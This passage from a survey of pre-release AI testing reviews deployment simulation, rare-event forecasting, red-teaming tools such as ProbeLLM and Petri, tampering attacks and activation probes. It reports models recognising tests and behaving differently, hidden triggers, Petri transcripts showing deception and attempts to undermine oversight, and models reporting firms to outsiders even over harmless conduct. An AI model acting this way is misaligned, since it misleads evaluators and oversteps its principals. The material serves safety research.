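Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a different model write the next reply, and used a third model to check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the resulting rates to forecast how often the model writing the replies would misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the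 change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation.

The predictions of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model was about as accurate overall as the researchers' predictions. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they may be able to fix.

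Real conversations have another advantage over written tests, because models can often tell when someone is testing them. GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of conventional test records as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It identified simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test would bias the statistics without anyone noticing.

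The 3/*n* bound still applies. As Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of catching it is about 10%. Past conversations also can't represent uses that become possible only with the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore describes the method as a complement to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

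### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only whether a model failed loses information about how likely it is to fail. If a model always refuses one request and refuses another 9,999 times in 10,000, testing each once will almost certainly produce two refusals, but the second request will cause trouble after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a particular query produces an unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for every query in a small test set and study how the highest values grow as the set gets larger.

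Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods from ordinary ones, suggests that for large *n*

$$-\log(-\log Q(n)) = c + d\,\log n$$

where *c* and *d* are constants. The researchers fit this straight line to the ten riskiest queries in the test set and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

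Suppose in a test set of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by a constant factor, here two-thirds. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.002, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 0.017. The model never produced the behaviour in testing, but the developer has reason to expect it soon after release.

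To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the riskiest one among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they fixed one harmful sentence per substance and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence, because this takes a single run. The calculation requires token probabilities, and therefore grey-box access. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before fine-tuning.

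Forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that a minority of forecasts were badly wrong. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries and not just the riskiest, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Underestimating the risk is the worse kind of error for a safety test, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

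A fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword that would indicate harm. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that the queries after release come from the same population as the test queries, so it can extend a test's results to more queries but not to different kinds of queries. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. A chatbot that receives billions of queries needs a much longer extrapolation, and nobody has checked whether the linear trend holds that far.

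### Estimating very small probabilities

With white-box access, testers can make a failure common on purpose and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues apply it to the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to one particular request. They find the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples and add that difference to its activations while it writes, which makes it much more willing to comply. They then draw *k* replies $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from this altered model and calculate

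$$\hat r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write reply $x_i$, $q(x_i)$ is the probability under the altered model, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 of 500 replies are harmful, and the original model is 4,000 times less likely than the altered one to write each of them. The estimate is then 200/500 divided by 4,000, or 1 in 10,000. In the paper's tests, such estimates agreed with those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

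Angell and colleagues used the saving to study how rewording a request changes the risk of a harmful reply. They had Grok-3 write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply to "How can I make someone feel inferior because of their gender?" was about 5 in a trillion. For "What are ways to belittle someone based on their gender?" it was 1.5 in 1,000. Plain sampling could check the second estimate, but the first is too small to check that way. When the researchers sampled replies to the riskiest paraphrases, harmful ones did appear sooner. Their direct comparison used 10,000 replies per request and left out requests that produced no harmful replies.

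In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how likely a random prompt is to make a model choose one particular token as its next word. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Python code that end in a colon. The target tokens had true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion prompts. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

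Two of the methods use importance sampling. They use gradients to find input tokens that make the target more likely, sample prompts rich in those tokens, and correct for the bias as above. These did best, but they have to find some prompts that trigger the behaviour. The other two extrapolate from ordinary activations and need no such prompts. The better one splits each final activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across prompts, assumes that the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 real activations it gets about 4.3 billion artificial ones, then counts how many would produce the target token.

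It came third, behind both forms of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still think the approach is worth pursuing, because in some cases no search can succeed. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function's results as random.

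Parulekar and Liu (2026) argue in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the older method's weak point is its assumption of independence. Uncorrelated parts of an activation can still depend on each other, and they find that this tends to make the method overestimate the probability of rare events. Their alternative reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a collection of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats. It was more accurate than the older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates heavily, the older method could score better, because it mostly errs by overestimating.

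The same staged approach works with black-box access if the tester can grade how bad each reply is. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to replies that run far too long or repeat themselves. A tester might start with 100 random prompts, keep the 10 that produce the longest replies, and vary those to get 100 new prompts whose replies are at least as long. If 20 of the 100 replies exceed the target length after three such rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to find 20 cases. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 runs. However, they build their prompts from random numbers, and they warn that the results are useful for comparing models but do not predict how often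 users will see the problem.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered. They have it write several replies in parallel, use its activations to judge which unfinished replies are heading towards the rare outcome, and spend more of the sampling budget on those.

### Does opacity prevent testing?

Testing outputs alone can justify using a model, much as trials have justified prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works. The comparison holds when the tests resemble later use and the failures that matter are common enough to show up. A bank that checks 30,000 randomly chosen customer questions can estimate its assistant's failure rate on similar questions without examining the model's internals. Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a side effect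 never appears in a trial of *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which is one reason rare side effects emerge only after approval. The same bound applies to tests of models. Models also pose two problems that drugs do not, because some can recognize a test and behave differently during it, and some users search for prompts that make them fail.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms will struggle to rule out behaviour they have not seen. His argument is strongest for hidden triggers. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt opens with four particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Anyone who knows the tokens can cause the failure at the first attempt, but there are $10^{20}$ possible openings, so 3 million random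 ones would have about a 1 in 30 trillion chance of including the right one. Three correct tokens out of four produce nothing unusual, so testers could not forecast the failure from near misses or find it with an adaptive search, which works by improving on partial successes.

Looking inside the model may not reveal the trigger either. Neel Nanda, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), argued that current tools miss too much to show that a model is free of hidden aims, though he would still use them alongside behavioural tests. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubting that a system with so many interacting parts can ever be explained briefly enough for a person to follow. Both objections apply to certifying a model as safe, but they have less force against the more modest uses of white-box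 access described above. Angell and colleagues cut the number of samples by a factor of 10 or more by adding a direction to the activations, which did not require knowing what any neuron means.

Wu and Hilton suggest using low-probability estimates to test for a model that behaves well only when it classifies its input as training. A tester would define a range of prompts wide enough to include any the model might receive after release, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action somewhere in that range. The tester would not need to find the prompt that triggers the action. So far, researchers have checked activation-based estimates of this kind only for single tokens in models of up to four layers, which were small enough to run billions of times to find the true probability.

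## Red-teaming: searching for inputs that make a model fail

Random prompts rarely hit a failure that only an unusual prompt triggers. Red-teamers go looking for such prompts, and they use the result of each attempt to decide what to try next. The search is a loop:

1. Propose an input.
2. Run the target, meaning the model under test, on that input.
3. Score the output for how badly the target failed.
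4. Use the score to choose the next input.

A tester might write ten rewordings of the bookshelf problem, notice that Phi-4 fails on the two that split the problem into smaller questions, and write the next ten in that style.

Scoring requires a definition of failure. In arithmetic, a failure is a wrong number, but it is less obvious what counts as a failure when a chatbot gives advice. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) therefore adds two stages before the search. First, testers collect varied outputs to see what the model tends to do. Then they choose labels that suit its intended use and train a classifier to apply them. The paper recommends this over an off-the-shelf classifier because models often fail in ways that nobody defined in advance.

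### People, models and agents as testers

Early red-teaming relied on human testers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from Anthropic, released 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew, while the other three types of model tested showed no such trend. Human testers can find serious failures, but *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they cover a small part of the possible prompts and that their work is hard to reproduce.

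In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, generate test questions for a chatbot based on the same model, instead of writing them by hand. A smaller model flagged offensive replies. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

They then used those failures to improve the question writer. The most effective method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the writer whenever the chatbot's reply looked offensive. The failure rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the writer kept repeating one successful pattern. A high failure rate can therefore come from finding the same weakness many times. With a stronger penalty for drifting from its original style, the writer produced questions about as varied and difficult as those of paid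 human testers.

People and models also found different failures. Of the human testers' questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% in the model's first batch and at most 19% after reinforcement learning. The model was better at finding inoffensive questions that made the target model fail.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated approaches had higher success rates than people on most of a set of security challenges, especially those that rewarded systematic exploration. People sometimes did better on challenges that called for creative reasoning. Such comparisons are rough because human testers vary widely in skill and automated ones often make orders of magnitude more attempts (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025).

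Testing a model with single questions misses failures that build up over a conversation. Perez and colleagues also generated whole dialogues and found that one offensive reply made further ones more likely. Newer investigator agents, which are language models with instructions and a set of tools, hold such conversations and adapt to the target model's behavior.

### ProbeLLM: from single errors to failure modes

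A list of 18,444 failures is difficult to act on. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a system that looks for failure modes, which are recurring patterns of error with a common cause. It uses only questions with a definite right answer, and it works as follows:

1. The program runs the target on questions from an existing benchmark until it has collected some failures. These become the starting points of two search trees, one for exploring new topics and one for trying close variations.
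2. It selects a tree, and then a question in that tree to build on.
3. A generator model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, writes a new question. To explore, it looks at a sample of earlier questions and picks a different topic. To vary a question, it changes details such as names or quantities. It can run Python code and search the web to establish the right answer.
4. The target answers, and a judge model compares its answer with the right one. The program adds the result to the record of every question on the path that led there.

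The selection in step 2 has to balance known weak spots against neglected ones. Let $N(v)$ be the number of tests that the program has built on question *v*, and let $E(v)$ be the number of those that the target failed. If *u* is the question one level above *v*, the program picks the *v* with the highest value of

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

The first term is the failure rate so far. The second is a bonus for questions with few tests, and β sets its size. Suppose $N(u)$ is 50 and β is 1. A branch with 12 failures in 20 tests scores 0.60 + 0.44 = 1.04, while a branch with 1 failure in 4 tests scores 0.25 + 0.99 = 1.24. The program tries the second branch despite its lower failure rate, since four tests are too few to dismiss it. If the next few tests there produce no failures, the bonus shrinks and the search returns to the first branch.

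When the budget runs out, GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failure. An embedding model turns each question and its error description into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups similar lists. Without the error descriptions, the groups would mostly reflect topics. A language model then names each group's failure mode after examining a few typical failures and some borderline ones, each paired with the most similar question that the target got right, to help it judge where the weakness ends.

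Huang and colleagues ran 100 tests from each of five benchmarks on 12 models, at an average cost of under 10 cents per test. The models failed 31% to 90% of the questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the failure rates were 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% with an earlier system, AutoDetect. These rates measure how well the search finds hard questions, so they don't show how often the models would fail for users.

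The search also found more kinds of failure than existing benchmarks did. Llama-3.1-8B's benchmark errors formed 4 clusters, while a nearly equal number of clustered errors from ProbeLLM formed 19. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the count rose from 2 to 11. In a comparison of model generations, GPT-3.5-turbo had 16 clusters and GPT-5.2 had 5, one of them on a narrow spectroscopy topic.

The cluster counts and failure rates are uncertain. In separate runs with other generators, the search found 10 clusters for GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of questions on average when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Llama is the weaker generator, so some of the additional failures recorded with its questions may come from faulty questions. Human reviewers judged the reference answer correct for about 94% of the questions they checked. If that sample is representative, wrong reference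 answers could account for up to a fifth of the lowest failure rate.

Between 32% and 50% of the failures fitted no cluster in the five models for which the researchers report this, so many of the failures the search finds remain isolated errors. ProbeLLM also misses failures in tasks without a single right answer, such as bad medical advice or a lie in the middle of a long conversation.

### Petri: from instructions to conversations

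Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, covers some of that ground. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another in conversation:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in plain language of a scenario and a behaviour to look for.
2. The auditor turns the seed into a situation. It writes the target's standing instructions, invents tools such as an email account or a file system, and sends the first message.
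3. The target replies or uses a tool, and the auditor makes up the tool's result. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another. It can also write the opening words of the target's next reply.
4. A judge model extracts the relevant quotations from the transcript and then scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.
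5. The researcher reads the highest-scoring transcripts and revises the seeds.

The search loop runs at two levels here, since the auditor adapts within a conversation and the researcher adapts between rounds.

In the first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models served as auditors, which gave 555 transcripts per target, and five judges scored each transcript. The transcripts included deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and help with harmful requests. The average scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because many seeds aren't designed to provoke the behaviour that a given dimension measures.

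In a clear robustness failure, some models with access to a fictional company's documents tried to report the company to outsiders for wrongdoing. Some did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea, and the documents said so.

Petri depends on people for scenario ideas. Anthropic found that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variations on existing ones. Petri will probably miss a failure if none of its seed scenarios come close to it. The auditor model also can't convincingly simulate complicated software. Scores vary with the judge model too, and GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower misalignment scores than the other judges did.

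A target may also recognize that it is being tested. Auditors have a distinctive style, using the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in real chats do. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seeds and a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The researchers relied on cases in which the target said it was being tested, and they have no firm evidence about unstated suspicions.

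With the added realism, the opportunities for bad behaviour came later and among more routine material, and some target models did not detect them. A lower score on taking drastic action without being asked could therefore mean either that the model behaved better or that it did not detect the opportunity.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic says an add-on to the third version runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software of a real deployment. This removes some of the clues that a model is being tested, but the scenario itself can still reveal the test. Anthropic has also found that Claude models often mistake real harmful situations for tests.

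### What white-box access adds

ProbeLLM and Petri can both work with black-box access. But when a model answers ten prompts correctly, a black-box tester often can't tell which one came closest to causing an error. Gradients show which changes to a prompt would bring an error closer, so the search can move towards a weakness before it has found any failures. Because prompts consist of whole tokens, the gradient only suggests promising changes, and the tester has to run the model to check them.

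Human testers and automated searches find different failures. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss unnatural but effective inputs that automated white-box search uncovers. People have also found strategies that work on many models but do not emerge from automated searches. Perez and colleagues chose not to use gradients because they wanted questions that a user might ask. That choice makes sense for a bank concerned about ordinary customers but not for one that expects attackers.

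Activations can also help testers decide which prompts to try. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, recorded Llama-2-13B's middle-layer activations at the last token of 100 requests and ten paraphrases of each. The further the worst paraphrase's activation lay from the original request's, the more the quality of the reply tended to drop, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A tester with thousands of paraphrases could use this distance to decide which to run first, but would often run harmless paraphrases before ones that degrade the reply.

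Researchers can also skip the prompt and change the activations directly. Fu and Barez add a list of numbers δ to the activations as a stand-in for a paraphrase that nobody has written. They look for the largest δ that hardly affects how well the model predicts a good reply:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the size of the change, $J_0$ and $J_\delta$ are the model's prediction errors without and with the change, and ε is a small tolerance. The limit on the error is meant to preserve the request's meaning, though it can't guarantee that. The researchers then trained models to give good replies despite these changes. On a test of paraphrased requests, this training improved results on the worst paraphrase by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning.

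*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses the same idea as a test, measuring how much less likely a model's original reply becomes when someone pushes its activations in a chosen direction. Even models with good safety training were fragile under such pushes. A fragile direction is only a warning, since there may be no real prompt with the same effect.

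Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared searches over prompts with direct changes to a model's internals. They used eight methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in versions of Llama-3-8B, then tried to restore it. Five attacks searched for prompts, some using gradients, and six others changed the activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test for three of the eight methods. The original model scored 70% on this test.

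| Forgetting method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best internal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting had mostly hidden the knowledge, but a tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The most effective internal attacks fine-tuned the weights, so the last column overstates what changes to activations alone can do. But across the 65 altered models, those that were vulnerable to changed activations also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Vulnerability to changed activations is therefore a useful warning of prompt attacks that testers haven't thought of, at least for variants of this one small model.

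### What a search can prove

A failing input proves that a weakness exists, as long as the scorer is right, and anyone with access to the model can rerun it. The failure could still depend on the prompt's exact wording. To check this, *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) took the top 45 prompts from each of nine automated searches, made 20 altered versions of each prompt, and sampled 100 replies per version. The failures mostly persisted. These were the searches' best finds, so weaker ones may be more sensitive to wording.

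A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. As Che and colleagues stress, the worst behaviour found so far is only a lower limit on the worst the model can do. The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply, because a search chooses each prompt based on earlier results. A search can also stop finding failures because its method can't reach those that remain. The system in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* kept finding new vulnerabilities after competing methods had levelled off. Finding nothing is more reassuring if the same method has already found failures deliberately planted in a similar model, which is what auditing games test.

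A failing input does not show why the model failed, because it usually differs from a working input in several ways, any of which could be responsible. Anthropic's researchers faced this problem with the models that reported harmless companies. They identified four possible influences from the transcripts, then changed the scenarios to test each one. The models' freedom to act alone, the involvement of the company's leaders and the presence of real wrongdoing all had substantial effects. Dramatic hints in the documents mattered only for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.

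In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used white-box search to find a patch that would make an image classifier mistake bees for flies. They restricted the search to patches that an image generator could produce, so that the result would contain recognizable shapes and not just noise. The resulting patch was full of coloured circles, which suggested that the classifier associated such circles with flies. To test this, the researchers pasted an ordinary photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence that the picture showed a bee to 97% confidence that it showed a fly. The test supports their guess about which shapes mislead the classifier, but it does not locate the activations or weights that connect those shapes with flies.

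## Probing: predicting failures from a model's activations

Fu and Barez measured how far a paraphrase moved a model's activations, which gave a rough warning that the reply might get worse. A probe uses more of the information in those activations. Researchers train it to distinguish prompts the model answered correctly from prompts it answered wrongly. If the probe also works on new prompts, a bank could use it to hold back a doubtful reply before a customer sees it, without knowing the right answer.

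*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with introducing linear probes, which they used to study image classifiers. Azaria and Mitchell later trained probes on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. The same method can predict the model's own errors if the labels instead mark whether its outputs are correct.

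### Fitting and testing a probe

An engineer who wants to know when Llama 3 8B will get a sum wrong could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a few thousand sums. For each one, save the activation *x* at a chosen layer and token. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because attention can bring it information from all the earlier ones.
2. Grade each answer and label the prompt: *l* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
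3. Set some of the prompts aside and fit the probe to the rest.
4. Score the prompts set aside and calculate the AUROC.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$\phi(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to make the average of this error as small as possible:

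$$-\,l\log\phi(x)-(1-l)\log\big(1-\phi(x)\big)$$

The error is small when the probe gives a high probability to a correct answer or a low one to a wrong answer. Suppose activations had only two numbers and fitting gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. An activation of (1.0, 0.4) has a total of 1.1, so the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer is 0.75. For (0.2, 0.9), the total is −1.0 and the probability is 0.27.

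Step 3 matters because real activations contain so many numbers. With 4,096 numbers to weight, a probe can separate almost any 4,097 activations perfectly, whatever their labels. If the engineer labelled 2,000 prompts by tossing a coin, the probe could still classify all of them correctly, but its AUROC on new prompts would be about 0.5. Rewordings of one question also belong on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognizing the question.

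### Information the model does not use

A probe can achieve a high AUROC on new prompts using information that the model itself does not use. Activations also encode the prompt's language, topic and length, and the probe will learn to use any of these that happens to predict the label.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes failed on even basic negation. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the probes had picked up other properties that correlated with truth in the training data. For example, a probe trained on simple statements might learn that "Paris" and "France" belong together, and so also rate "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

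One control compares the probe with predictors that read only the visible text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies this control to a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. The probe read the activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each reply, before the model had stated an answer. Its AUROC for predicting whether the eventual answer would be right was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple surface features of the text and 0.641 for a classifier based on word counts. However, the probe did not beat a fine-tuned language model that read the same text, and the sample contained only 45 wrong answers.

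Part of what a probe learns may be which questions are hard. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a separate language model on records of other models' right and wrong answers. That model could also predict the errors of models outside its training set, and it generalized better to new models than to new sets of questions. A tester who has only those records might therefore get useful warning of failures without reading activations.

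A stronger control is to change the activations along the probe's direction. If the model uses what the probe found, its answer should change too. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests whether models keep track of which obligation in a prompt belongs to whom. A probe reads the answer from the activations, and when this differs from the model's own answer, an automatic correction pushes the activations towards the probe's reading. The correction raised accuracy on all eight models tested, so the direction affects the model's answer and is not merely correlated with the right one.

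### Four ways to predict an error

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this difference between information that is present and information that is used. The Stanford University team tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after prompt changes that should not matter. The five tasks were naming the person who receives an object, checking whether a price falls in a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions from the broad benchmark MMLU, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

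They made two changes to each task, such as adding typos or translating part of the prompt, and deliberately picked changes that lowered accuracy. They fitted each predictor on the original prompts, then tested it on both the original and changed prompts, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The simplest predictor is the model's own confidence, which requires only the token probabilities. If $c_i$ is the probability of the *i*th token in a set *S* of answer tokens, the confidence score is

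$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\log c_i$$

A two-token name with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores −0.16. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long answers from seeming uncertain just because they are long. The second predictor is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt.

The other two predictors start from a description of how the model solves the task. For the prompt "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a book to", the right answer is Anna, the name that appears only once. Earlier research suggested that models first work out whether the answer is the first or second name, then copy the name in that position. Huang and colleagues call the position a causal variable, an intermediate result that the answer depends on.

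To find where the model stores it, they use interchange interventions, which swap part of an activation between two prompts:

1. Run a base prompt, such as the one about Anna and Ben. The position is "first" and the answer is Anna.
2. Run a source prompt in which Carl and Dora are at the shop and Carl gives the book. The position is "second" and the answer is Dora.
3. Run the base prompt again, but replace the part of the activation that may hold the position with the same part from the source prompt.
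4. Check whether the model now answers "Ben", the second name in the base prompt.

"Ben" is the right answer to neither prompt, so the swap cannot have worked simply by copying a finished answer.

The part to swap is rarely a neat block of numbers, so they search for a set of directions. Let *Q* be a table whose rows are directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The altered activation is

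$$r_{\text{new}}=(I-Q^{\top}Q)\,r_{\text{base}}+Q^{\top}Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

The first term is the base activation without its component along those directions (*I* leaves a list of numbers unchanged), and the second is the source activation's component along them. If *Q* had a single row, (1, 0, 0), then swapping the source (7, 1, 4) into the base (3, 5, 2) would give (7, 5, 2). The researchers adjusted *Q* using gradients to make the expected answers more likely, with 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. For the name task, they used 256 directions at the last token of the repeated name's second appearance, around layers 9 to 12.

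Counterfactual simulation then tests whether a new answer came about in the same way. Suppose the names are Li Bai and Du Fu, Du Fu gives the book, and the model answers "Li Bai", which implies that the position is "first". The tester saves the part of the activation that should hold the position and inserts it into *k* prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. Each should now produce its own first name. The score is the share that do:

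$$f=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}_i=\text{expected answer}_i\big]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. If nine out of ten prompts give their first name, the score is 0.9. If only five do, "Li Bai" probably did not come from the usual procedure and is less likely to be right.

Value probing is a shortcut that takes less compute. The researchers train a probe to read the value of the causal variable, here "first" or "second", and use the probability of the likelier value as the score. A reading of 97% to 3% scores 0.97, and one of 55% to 45% scores 0.55. An ordinary probe needs examples of failure, but both of these methods can be set up using only prompts that the model gets right, which helps when failures are rare.

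### What happened with Chinese names

One shifted version of the name task replaced common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, and the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the confidence of the first few tokens and 0.607 for the last-token probe. A test set of 512 right and 512 wrong answers has about 262,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Counterfactual simulation would put fewer than 800 of them in the wrong order, confidence about 61,000 and the probe about 103,000.

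The shifted prompt had a different ending as well as different names. It ended with "Answer:", while the original ended with an unfinished sentence ("The non-repeated name in the sentence is"). The different ending may have been a particular problem for a probe fitted to the last token.

The table gives one shift from each task. For confidence, it shows the best of the four versions that the researchers tried.

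| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| City question in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Misleading extra option in MMLU | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
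| Reworded Harry Potter question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation came first on 8 of the 10 shifted tasks and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. But its leads over confidence on the translated city question and the reworded Harry Potter question are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

On the original price prompts, the last-token probe scored higher, 0.955 to 0.907. A developer who compared the two on those prompts would have chosen the probe, which would have lost most of its usefulness when customers typed a different currency sign.

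Another experiment on the city task varied the size of the shift. The prompt gave two solved examples from one country, then asked about a city in a different country. The model was 89% accurate with examples from Vietnam and 72% accurate with examples from Suriname. One confidence score worked well with the Vietnamese examples, at 0.933, but fell to 0.739 with the Surinamese ones. Counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

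Huang and colleagues also used the located variable as a control on ordinary probes. They trained one probe on the part of the activation that holds the variable (the causal part) and another on the remainder, which the model should not need for the task. On the original name prompts, the probe on the causal part predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.914, and the probe on the remainder reached 0.737. With Chinese names, the scores fell to 0.806 and 0.541, as one would expect if the probe on the remainder had learned a coincidental correlation. But when the researchers rewrote the name task as a short story with a question, the probe on the remainder did better, scoring 0.749 against 0.665.

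A part of the activation can also strongly affect the answer but predict errors poorly. Huang and colleagues found this in some earlier layers. They suggest that the model computes the intermediate results in these layers easily, whether or not its final answer is correct.

### How much must be known beforehand
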